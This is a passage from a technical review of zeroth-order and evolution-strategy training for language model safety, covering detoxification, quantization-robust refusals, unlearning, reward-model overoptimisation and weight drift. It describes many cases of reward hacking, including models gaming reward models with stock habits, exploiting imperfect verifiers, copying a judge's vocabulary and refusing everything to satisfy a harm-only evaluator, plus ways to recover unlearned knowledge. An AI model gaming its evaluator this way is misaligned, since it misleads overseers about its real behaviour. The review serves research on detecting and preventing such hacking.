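The approach comes from an earlier paper on toxic language, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), which used the same estimator on base models. These models continue a text and have had no safety training. Perspective, a service that rates how toxic a text is, provided the score, and the method stopped once a 20-token continuation scored below 0.5.

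The hardest test had 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. A prompt counted as toxic if at least one of its three continuations scored above 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more fluent text. The model used to measure it here was a larger one from the same family.

| Model | Toxic prompts, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
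|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 0.3% | 4.13 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% | 0.3% | 4.28 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 6.0% | 3.54 | 5.21 |

Unlike the later safety work, this study rescored the finished texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that was not used in the optimisation. Detoxify's scores for the worst of the three continuations averaged 0.114 for GPT-2 and 0.123 for Llama. Without the method, Perspective's averages were 0.591 and 0.572, and Saglam and Kalogerias report that Detoxify scored the untreated models similarly. Most of the improvement therefore also appeared in Detoxify's scores.

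The method's lead over RAD, which uses a learned reward model to change next-token probabilities, carried over less well to Detoxify. At similar perplexity, GPT-2's continuations scored 0.053 lower with the zeroth-order method than with RAD on Perspective, but only 0.007 lower on Detoxify. Part of the lead on GPT-2 may therefore have been specific to Perspective. It is also uncertain whether the main improvement would carry over between classifiers of harmful instructions, since such instructions can be polite and contain no telltale words.

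Further experiments tested the method at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the text much more random. To reduce the noise, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight continuations for each version of the prompt, so each round needed 72 responses instead of 9. In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 99.1% of the prompts without the method and for none with it. The text became noticeably less fluent, with perplexity rising from 7.66 to 13.98. With the strongest version of RAD, 22.6% of the prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation, and perplexity was 12.22.

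### Ten zeroth-order steps after safety training

Liu, Wu and colleagues used zeroth-order steps to make safety training more durable. Companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits each so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can weaken its refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 8.3% of HarmBench requests, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3. This rose to 37.0% after both the weights and the activations (the intermediate results) were rounded to 4 bits.

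The method starts with 100 steps of ordinary gradient descent on 800 safety examples. It then adds noise to each layer in turn, and separately rounds its weights, to find the layers where these changes raise the safety loss most. Finally, it applies ten zeroth-order steps to those layers, using mirrored perturbations and eight samples per update.

All the training steps used the same differentiable loss on the training examples. Llama Guard 3 evaluated only the finished models, so the models were not trained on a black-box safety score. The table gives the attack success rates from that evaluation.

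| Change made to the model before testing | Original model | After 100 ordinary steps | After 10 further zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Noise added to weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise added to activations | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

The ordinary steps account for most of the improvement. The zeroth-order steps made no difference to the unperturbed model and helped most when both weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 300 prompts. At that size, one percentage point is only three responses, and the fall from 25.0% to 17.7% is 22 fewer harmful responses.

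Llama Guard 3 also gave the most favourable result of the three measures that Liu and colleagues used. In the same 4-bit setting, the share of responses classed as harmful fell from 14.7% to 12.3% under HarmBench's own classifier, and from 31.7% to 27.3% under a simpler test that counts a response as harmful unless it opens with a standard refusal phrase.

Chance may explain some of the improvement after rounding. In another version of the experiment, the ten zeroth-order steps could change every layer, but they moved the model's perplexity on ordinary text only from 9.4069 to 9.4067. Under the weight noise in the table, all three measures gave the same attack rates as before the steps. The model had evidently barely changed, yet with 4-bit weights its attack rate according to Llama Guard fell from 8.3% to 5.7%. Rounding can magnify tiny differences because a weight near the boundary between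 two 4-bit values may round to either one.

After rounding, the rate also varied widely with the choice of layers. With 4-bit weights and activations, it was 17.7% for the layers that Liu and colleagues selected, but 23.3% and 26.3% for layers chosen by two standard pruning criteria. The last figure is worse than the 25.0% before any zeroth-order steps. These differences could mean that the selection method works well, or that rounding produces large random variation. Repeating the ten steps with different random seeds would help show which.

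Liu and colleagues controlled for the extra training by comparing 110 ordinary steps with a mix of 100 ordinary and 10 zeroth-order steps. The mix had lower average attack rates under every perturbation they tested. The ten zeroth-order steps took 152 seconds and used at most 26 gigabytes of memory, compared with a peak of 82 gigabytes for ordinary training.

Their tests of a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, show that safety judges can be unreliable on incoherent text. After safety training and rounding to 4-bit weights and activations, the model had a perplexity of about 3,800, so it could hardly write coherent text. HarmBench's classifier rated 0.3% of its responses harmful, Llama Guard 3 rated 86.7% harmful, and the refusal-phrase test counted all of them as harmful. A trainer who used a large perturbation scale would face the same problem, because whether broken models look safe or dangerous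 could depend on the judge.

Liu and colleagues describe zeroth-order optimisation as ineffective for all of safety training because it converges more slowly and less stably. Their argument is a proof that training converges if the step size is below a limit that shrinks as the number of weights grows. But MeZO's results show that such worst-case limits can be far too pessimistic for fine-tuning.

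The proof also relies on a doubtful bound, which puts the variance of a gradient estimate at no more than 64dσ²L⁴, where d is the number of weights, σ is the noise scale and L is the steepest slope of the loss. This bound goes to zero as the noise shrinks, but for a linear loss, the variance from one random direction is (d + 1)‖g‖² at any noise scale, as follows from the squared length calculated earlier. The bound therefore can't hold in general, and the step-size limits that depend on it are unreliable.

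### Do the steps find flatter minima?

The theoretical case for these refinement steps is that they should move a model to a flatter region of the loss, where rounding or noise in the weights should raise the loss less. As the Taylor expansion earlier showed, smoothing a loss adds a penalty proportional to its total curvature, the trace of the Hessian. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether zeroth-order training reaches flat regions.

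One of their examples, reduced to two weights y and z, has the loss (yz − 1)²/2. The loss is zero whenever yz = 1, but the trace of the Hessian at these solutions is y² + z², so some are much flatter than others.

| Solution | Trace | Loss after adding 0.1 to z |
|---|---|---|
| y = 4, z = 0.25 | 16.06 | 0.080 |
| y = 1, z = 1 | 2 | 0.005 |

Ordinary gradient descent with very small steps preserves the imbalance between the weights, (y² − z²)/2, so it usually ends at an unbalanced solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that under zeroth-order training the average imbalance decays towards zero at a rate of 2σ² per unit of training time, where σ is the perturbation scale and an update with step size η counts as η units. Training therefore drifts towards the flattest solution, and does so faster when σ is larger.

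Zhang and colleagues prove that zeroth-order training on a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, approaches the flattest minimum, meaning the one where the trace of the Hessian is smallest. The proof also requires the loss to be smooth up to its third derivatives, and the number of steps grows as d⁴/ε², where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted excess in the trace. Language models violate the convexity assumption, and d⁴ is enormous for them. Zhang and colleagues also provide more direct evidence from an experiment. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with a zeroth-order method, their estimate of the trace decreased.

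This mechanism may be too slow to explain what ten steps did to Llama. With σ = 0.001 and ten steps of size 0.01, both within the range Liu and colleagues tried, the imbalance in the two-weight example would shrink by only 0.00002%. Curvature can change much more sharply in a large network, so the example does not rule out a real effect. But the evidence from Llama is attack rates under perturbation, not measurements of curvature.

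Flatness also doesn't require a zeroth-order method when the loss is differentiable. The gradient of the smoothed loss is the average gradient of the perturbed models:

∇f_σ(θ) = E[∇f(θ + σu)]

A trainer can add noise to the weights, backpropagate, and apply the resulting gradient to the original weights. This smooths the loss in the same way as zeroth-order estimation, with much less variance, but needs the memory for a backward pass. Zhang and colleagues mention several gradient-based methods that seek flat minima, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on perturbed weights. Comparing the zeroth-order steps with such a method would show whether they improve robustness or are simply a low-memory way to smooth the loss.

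### Making unlearning harder to undo

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or instructions for causing harm, without retraining it from scratch. Lang and colleagues studied how the choice of optimiser affects how well this lasts. They minimised a sum of two losses:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted text, and the retain loss preserves its performance on other text. The number λ sets the balance between them. One common version of the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed. Another treats the unwanted text as a rejected response in preference training. These losses are differentiable, so the reason to use a zeroth-order method is again robustness rather than the lack of a gradient.

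In the main tests, Lang and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books from one model with 7 billion weights and BBC news articles from another. They then tried to restore the knowledge by rounding the weights to 4 bits or by briefly training the model again on some of the removed text. They also used WMDP, a benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge.

One experiment compared three optimisers that use different amounts of information. Sophia uses gradients and estimates of curvature, Adam uses only gradients, and 1-bit Adam keeps only the sign of each entry in Adam's update. All three produced similar forgetting before the models' weights were rounded to 4 bits. After rounding, the model trained with Sophia recovered the most forgotten material, followed by the one trained with Adam, and both recovered much more than the one trained with 1-bit Adam.

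Smoothing can't explain this comparison, because none of the three optimisers works by perturbing the weights. The size of the weight changes may partly explain it. For example, if the 4-bit values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.021 to 0.024, both round to 0.02, so rounding erases the change. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this explanation, that larger learning rates make unlearning more resistant to rounding.

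Zeroth-order methods use even less information than 1-bit Adam. Lang and colleagues found that these methods made unlearning less precise but more resistant to changes in the weights. This trade-off makes pure zeroth-order unlearning harder to judge. A model that has forgotten less has less to recover, so a fair comparison needs models that had forgotten equally well before an attack tried to recover the knowledge. Lang and colleagues therefore developed a hybrid that combines ordinary and zeroth-order updates, and they report that it makes forgetting more durable without reducing its quality.

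### Training on a learned preference score

Galatolo, Dai and colleagues trained the weights of Llama 3.2 1B on scores for text it generated. The scores came from a reward model, which they updated after each training iteration. For a conversation task, they used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained models for summarisation and translation.

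Galatolo and colleagues' method, ZOPrO, uses the two-point estimator with directions that combine the model's overall weight change in the previous iteration with fresh noise. The previous change dominates at first, and the share of noise grows as the iteration proceeds. ZOPrO also removes any component of the noise that lies along the reward model's latest weight change, because the researchers found that the two models' changes were nearly at right angles.

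That last restriction probably has little effect, because removing one direction leaves almost the whole space to search. Random directions in so large a space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so the observation is not evidence of a special relationship between the models. Reusing the previous weight change is more likely to help, because it sums many noisy steps and may point in a useful direction more reliably than any one of them.

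The table compares one training iteration of ZOPrO with one iteration of each of two policy gradient methods. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and ZOPrO uses the same objective.

| Method | Change in reward and time, conversation | Summarisation | Translation | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.40 in 5 h 30 min | +0.70 in 49 min | +0.11 in 1 h 15 min | 18 GB |
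| RLOO | +0.50 in 5 h | +0.15 in 42 min | +0.20 in 36 min | 18.5 GB |
| ZOPrO | +0.25 in 1 h 20 min | +0.17 in 14 min | +0.15 in 6 min | 12 GB |

ZOPrO was the fastest on every task and used about a third less memory, while its reward gain was between those of the other two methods. Its gain per minute was the highest on translation and nearly twice RLOO's on conversation, but slightly below PPO's on summarisation. These rates cover a single iteration, so they do not show which method would end up with the highest reward. With ZOPrO, the model soon produced incoherent text if the step size or the perturbation scale was too large, and did not improve if they were too small.

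The conversation task is only partly a safety experiment, because its reward combines harmlessness with helpfulness. In one published example, a user asks for a gun to carry without anyone noticing, and the trained model advises against it. The reward model gave this response −0.52 and gave another response, about the pressure of a gas, 0.05. Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable, but the example shows that the reward is not a simple measure of safety.

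Galatolo and colleagues measured progress mainly through the reward, and they acknowledge that a fuller evaluation would need people or automated judges to compare the models' outputs. They did not report an attack success rate or use a separate harm classifier, so their results show that a zeroth-order method can raise a learned preference score, but not whether the model became safer.

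## Overfitting to the evaluator

Testing on new prompts helps distinguish the two forms of overfitting. The score drops if the model has adapted to its training prompts, but stays high if the model exploits the evaluator's mistakes, because the evaluator makes the same mistakes on the new prompts.

### Reusing the same prompts

An optimiser can overfit to a fixed set of questions even if it receives only its own scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit predicted labels and a public leaderboard reports the share they got right. A contestant can climb the leaderboard by submitting random guesses and combining them according to their scores.

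Suppose the contestant submits 100 lists of coin flips as answers to 1,000 yes/no items. Each list gets about 500 items right, give or take 16. The contestant then takes a vote on every item, weighting each list by how far it scored above or below 50%. Getting any one item right raises a list's score by 0.1 percentage points, so on each item the lists with the right answer have slightly more weight on average. With k lists and n items, the combined list gets about Φ(√(k/n)) of the items right, which is 62% here. On new items it would still get 50%, because the answers are random.

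Blum and Hardt's version keeps only the lists that did at least as well as chance and gives them equal votes, which would reach about 57% in this example. They prove that the gain is at least of order √(k/n). Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this gain if the rounding error is at most about 1/√n, or 3 percentage points for 1,000 items.

An ES update also adds up random vectors weighted by their scores, so a perturbation that got lucky on the training prompts counts as much as one that improved the model. In their Countdown runs, Qiu and colleagues collected 15,000 scores on the same 200 problems. If a model could adjust its answer to each problem separately, those scores would be more than enough for it to fit all 200 without learning any arithmetic.

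A language model can't easily make such separate adjustments. Its weights affect its responses to every prompt, so a change that helps on the training prompts often helps on others too. Training also usually has a real slope to follow, whereas the coin flips had none. The Countdown models improved greatly on 2,000 problems they had not trained on, which luck on the training problems can't explain. Policy gradients carry the same risk when they reuse prompts.

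Drawing new prompts for every update reduces the risk. The gradient measured on a sample of prompts is the gradient over all prompts plus an error that depends on the sample. If the sample never changes, a similar error pushes the weights the same way at every update, whereas errors from different samples partly cancel. Safety training often can't draw new prompts every time, because only a few prompts provoke violations and the trainer has to keep reusing them.

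Repeatedly using the same validation prompts to choose a model also causes overfitting. Suppose a trainer measures 50 versions of a model on 200 prompts and keeps the best. If every version has a true violation rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the best one will appear to have a rate of about 2%. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A trainer could use this rule to choose a checkpoint, but not to compute ES updates, because those depend on small score differences that the Ladder doesn't report.

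Reuse does not always cause much overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found that the leading scores on the public and private test sets differed no more than expected by chance. They suggest that contestants who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are already following something like the Ladder.

### Optimising a flawed evaluator

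*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration that optimisation can exploit an evaluator. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its preferences. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

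The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation erodes them. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain is back to zero by d = 5. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

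Random errors in the evaluator can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each point of proxy score above the average brings half a point of true quality. Optimisation is inefficient, but true quality still rises. As Gao and colleagues point out, a decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that is larger for the unusual responses that optimisation favours.

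*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL budget. Increasing K therefore stops helping once K exceeds about log M, and doubling the useful budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

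Recent language models still exploit reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a policy gradient to train a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and on creative writing. They tracked quality with benchmarks that played no part in the reward.

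| Task and benchmark | Peak, reward model only | After 200 steps, reward model only | After 200 steps, with added penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The reward model's score rose throughout, while benchmark scores peaked and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties in the last column come from Dynalize, the method Baldo and colleagues propose. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for one of them. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not stop the hacking.

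Pass/fail evaluators have the same weakness. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a checker that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. When they trained a language model against an imperfect checker, the reward rose while correctness fell.

Their theory explains when this happens. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups of responses: correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let q be the share of errors among accepted responses. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, q grows when

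(s_E − s_C)·(s_C − s_R) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0

The term containing q is never negative, and it grows as errors become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. The other term is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors, and by more. If this second term is negative enough, correct responses become more common relative to accepted errors.

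This analysis applies however the trainer estimates the gradient. If the model samples its responses and σ is small enough, the average ES update points in the same direction as the policy gradient, so it has the same tendency to favour errors the evaluator accepts. Any greater resistance to this in ES would have to come from a larger σ or from the randomness of individual updates.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from training scores. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. The checker returns the same scores in both, so training produces the same record of prompts, responses, scores and weights. No monitor that relies only on this record can distinguish the two worlds. A person who reads the responses can, but only by using outside knowledge of what counts as correct.

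### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, based mainly on an experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. They used only two training prompts, "Solve: 3+5=" and a question about whether penguins can fly. The reward was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's response and the shortest correct answer, and did not depend on whether the response was correct.

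The researchers ran both methods for 1,000 updates with 30 responses per prompt, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. GRPO had a KL penalty with weight β, which they set to either zero or one of ten values from 0.01 to 1, while ES had none. They then tested the models on eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sampled 20 responses to each. In the table, a reward of 1 means a perfect length and 0 means a length that is off by 2,000 characters. The table includes only settings with an average reward above 0.85.

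| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

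With no KL penalty or a very weak one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages for those two settings exclude those models. Models trained with ES never produced such strings, although their rewards were as high, and their results varied much less between runs. A slightly stronger penalty also prevented the problem in GRPO. The reward was then close to the best ES result, but the KL divergence was about twice as large.

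Eight ES runs without hacking are weak evidence that hacking is rare. If each run had a 31% chance of hacking, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in eight runs. The experiment also covers only one model, one reward and two training prompts.

The reward did not favor nonsense over a good answer. "Paris" and "#####" both have five characters, so both receive the highest possible reward as answers to a question about the capital of France. In safety training, a hack may score higher than any honest response, for example when a classifier gives low scores to careful refusals that mention the harmful subject. The experiment can't show whether ES would avoid hacks that score higher than honest responses.

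The ES models also did not reach the maximum reward. A reward of 0.919 means that the responses differed from the ideal length by 162 characters on average. That average may include many very short answers and a few long ones, and it can't be used to predict what would happen with further training. Answering "Rome" when asked for the capital of France would also earn nearly the full reward, and the rewards and KL divergences in the table don't measure how often the short answers were correct.

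### Does averaging over a neighbourhood prevent hacking?

Qiu and colleagues explain the result by the fact that ES optimises the average score of a neighbourhood of models, while reinforcement learning optimises a single model. In their account, most models near one that has found a hack usually score badly, so the average around it is low and ES does not converge on it.

ES optimises the average score over a neighbourhood, and how well this protects against hacks depends on the neighbourhood's size. Suppose a model has one weight, and a hack scores 1 within a distance w of some point and 0 elsewhere, while honest behaviour scores 0.8 over a wide region. At the centre of the hack, the smoothed score is the probability that the noise stays within w, which is 2Φ(w/σ) − 1. If σ equals w, this is 0.68, which is below the honest region's 0.8. Halving σ raises it to 0.95, so the hack then scores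 higher than honest behaviour.

Smoothing should discourage complicated hacks that depend on a precise combination of weights more than it discourages simple habits that survive almost any small change. If a hack required ten independent directions in weight space to stay within 2σ of their ideal values, only 63% of perturbed models would keep it, and training would again favor the honest region.

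ES also doesn't guarantee that models with weights close to the final model's will score well. In the Sudoku experiments of Dailey and colleagues, ES kept improving the unperturbed model after every perturbed one had become worse. ES follows the gradient of the perturbed models' average score, but the trainer keeps the unperturbed model, which can sit on a peak narrower than the noise. Reinforcement learning averages over sampled responses, and a trainer who wants to average over weights as well can add noise to them before computing a policy gradient.

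The claim that hacks are isolated has some support. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite a finding by Ackermann and colleagues that hacking is closely associated with sharp minima. If sharpness fully explained hacking, training methods that seek flat regions should prevent it. Deng and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary training with two methods that favour smooth or flat regions. They used policy gradients to train a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt.

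| Method | True reward after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Both smoothing methods delayed the hacking, but neither prevented it. Restricting updates to directions learned from a short period of training on clean data worked better, with a true reward of at least 0.51 after two passes. The results are preliminary, and neither smoothing method is the same as averaging over normal noise. But they show that a hack can persist under training that favours flat regions, and that a delay could look like resistance if a test stops too early.

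Many plausible hacks of a safety evaluator survive small changes to the model's weights. For example, if an evaluator checks only for harm, a model can score perfectly by refusing every request. Small weight changes would rarely stop it from refusing, whereas a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones has to stay close to a boundary between them. As in the earlier pass/fail example, smoothing rewards a model for moving further inside the safe region even after it has passed, and with this evaluator the point furthest inside may be universal refusal.

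Evolutionary methods have a long record of exploiting flawed objectives. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects many examples. In one, a system that had to repair a list-sorting program produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another, evolved players of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board made moves so far away that their opponents ran out of memory and crashed. These systems mostly mutated programs or simulated creatures and selected the best, so they did not smooth the objective as ES does.

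In a closer precedent, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter used a simple form of ES in 2018 to train neural networks on Atari games. In Q*bert, one network exploited a bug that gave it close to a million points without advancing to the next level. ES found this exploit even though it seems to have been fragile, as the same network scored low in most of its test runs.

Search over text can also exploit an evaluator without changing any weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own prompt to score better with a judge. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

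Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared evolutionary search over written strategies with reinforcement learning. They simulated laws and regulations with known loopholes and rewarded strategies that did well under the rules. In rules based on real regulations, evolutionary search found 53% of the loopholes and reinforcement learning found 61%. In fictional settings, evolutionary search found 59% and reinforcement learning found 52%. The comparison does not test the smoothing argument, because the evolutionary search changed text instead of weights, but it does show that hacking does not depend on using a policy gradient.

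A simpler explanation for the conciseness result may be that the two methods explore differently. GRPO samples its tokens, so a meaningless symbol with a probability of 0.001 would appear about 60 times in the 60,000 responses of a training run, and each appearance could earn a reward. ES uses greedy decoding, so the symbol appears only if a perturbation makes it the most probable token. Qiu and colleagues also note that sampling at every step makes it easier to find a hack by chance. Greedy decoding would protect ES from hacks that the original model almost never produces, but not from refusals, stock phrases or evasive answers, which a chat model already produces often.

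### How to test for resistance to hacking

A convincing test would need an evaluator with a known flaw, where exploiting the flaw scores higher than honest behaviour. It would compare ES at several values of σ, GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and a policy gradient with added weight noise. If averaging over weights prevents hacking, the added noise should also reduce hacking under the policy gradient, and hacking under ES should become more frequent as σ shrinks. Running GRPO with very little sampling randomness would help separate the effect of averaging from that of exploration.

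The claim that hacks are isolated takes less compute to check, because the test needs no further training. A researcher could take a GRPO model that has already learned a hack, add noise at the scale ES would use, and count how many perturbed copies still use the hack. If nearly all of them do, the hack is not isolated at that scale, and smoothing does little to help ES avoid it.

Each method needs enough runs to estimate how often it hacks. If GRPO hacked in five of ten runs and ES in none of ten, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. It would take 29 runs without hacking to show with 95% confidence that ES hacks in fewer than 10% of runs. Training should also continue well after the score levels off, since hacking can appear late.

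The trainer should keep three separate sets of prompts: one for training, one for choosing settings and checkpoints, and one for a single final test. The final set should include kinds of request absent from training, as well as harmless requests to expose needless refusals. A lower score on fresh prompts than on training prompts suggests overfitting to the training prompts. If the score doesn't drop, the model may still be hacking the evaluator. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that hacking strategies can carry over to new prompts and even to different evaluation setups.

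A second evaluator, never used in training, should score the same responses. It is most informative if its errors differ from those of the training evaluator. Two classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so a rule-based check or a judge with access to reference answers may be a better choice. Scores are normally somewhat lower on the second evaluator even without hacking, because any optimiser partly selects for random errors in the training evaluator. It therefore matters whether the drop is smaller for ES than for GRPO at the same training score. The experiment with OpenAI's moderation service had no second evaluator, so it could not measure this.

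Human reviewers should read a random sample of the responses that the training evaluator approved, without knowing which method produced them. If about 5% of approved responses are harmful, estimating that share to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 reviews. At 30 seconds each, that is about four hours, far less than human ratings for training would take. Moya and colleagues also use audited responses during training, to steer updates away from errors the evaluator accepted. In their language-model experiment, this reduced errors and increased correct responses.

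The fairest comparison is between models with the same score on the training evaluator, because a method that has optimised less has had less opportunity to hack. Comparing at equal KL divergence is less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, although the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both. They warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, since some changes to a model increase KL without affecting either score. The sideways movement in ES could do this, so ES might look safer at equal KL only because less of its movement had gone into raising the score.

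KL is still worth reporting, as Qiu and colleagues do, because it shows how far each model has moved to reach a given reward. But a KL penalty is not a reliable defence against hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on the settings. Liu, Mou and colleagues found that the penalty hardly changed how many loopholes their models discovered.

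## Drift and the loss of other abilities

A model that learns a number puzzle through evolution strategies can get worse at unrelated tasks. The most likely cause is that each update has a component perpendicular to the gradient, and these components accumulate over hundreds of updates.

### The random walk

Suppose the score does not depend on the weights at all, so that only evaluator noise separates the perturbed models. Each update then moves every weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. Movements in different updates are independent, so their variances add. After T updates of a model with d weights, the expected squared distance from the original weights is

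E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N

Dailey and colleagues trained about 7.6 billion weights with T = 500, α = 0.0005 and N = 30. For these values, the formula gives a squared distance of about 31,700, or a distance of about 178. A typical weight moves by about 0.002, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise in one perturbation.

Each update has a length of about 8, so 500 updates in a straight line would cover 4,000. The sideways movement covers only 178 because later updates partly undo earlier ones. Movement along the gradient adds up in full if the gradient keeps its direction, but it averages at most α per update, or 0.25 over the run. The model therefore moves about 700 times as far sideways as along the gradient.

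*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* derives the formula and tests it on two language models, using 500 updates with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For Qwen3-4B, the predicted growth in squared distance was 75.4 per update, and the measured growth was 72.7. For Llama 3.2 3B, the prediction was 60.2 and the measurement was 61.7. Both predictions are within 4% of the measurements, although the formula has no constants fitted to the data.

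This close match implies that the score hardly restrains most of the weights. In directions where the score curves, each update tends to pull the weights back towards their best values, so the drift levels off, but nothing pulls them back in flat directions. The weights most clearly restrained were the gains in the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal signals and make up a tiny share of the weights. In Llama, most of these gains had covered 90% of their final distance by about update 130.

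Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't affect performance on puzzles may still affect reading comprehension or refusals. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights in such a flat direction, but ES keeps moving them, even after the model has learned all it can from the task.

### Similar accuracy, different weights

The same study trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn: the Countdown number puzzle, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes/no reading comprehension. ES had 100 updates per task. In single-task training, ES and GRPO had reached similar accuracy but changed the weights in very different ways.

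| Change from the original model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after the first task | 87 | 1.0 |
| Distance after the fourth task | 173 | 1.8 |
| Weights changed by 0.00001 or less, after the fourth task | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Stable rank, after the fourth task | 1,078 | 103 |

Stable rank is roughly the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix. The random-walk formula predicts both ES distances to within 1%.

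ES and GRPO changed the weights in nearly orthogonal directions, with cosine similarities between 0.0001 and 0.0003. Yet models on the straight line between the final ES and GRPO weights kept their accuracy on the four tasks. One would expect this if both methods made a similar small useful change and ES added a long random walk through directions that have little effect on performance on those tasks.

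Distance alone is a poor measure of damage, because ES moves a model much farther than GRPO does but causes less harm per unit of distance. When the researchers moved a model step by step along each method's direction of change, scores on general tests fell faster along the GRPO direction, while the ES direction did about as much harm as a random one.

After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Qiu and colleagues found a lower KL divergence with ES than with GRPO when they trained for conciseness, and ES also had the lower divergence here on Countdown itself (0.21 against 0.38). But training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 with ES and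 0.01 with GRPO.

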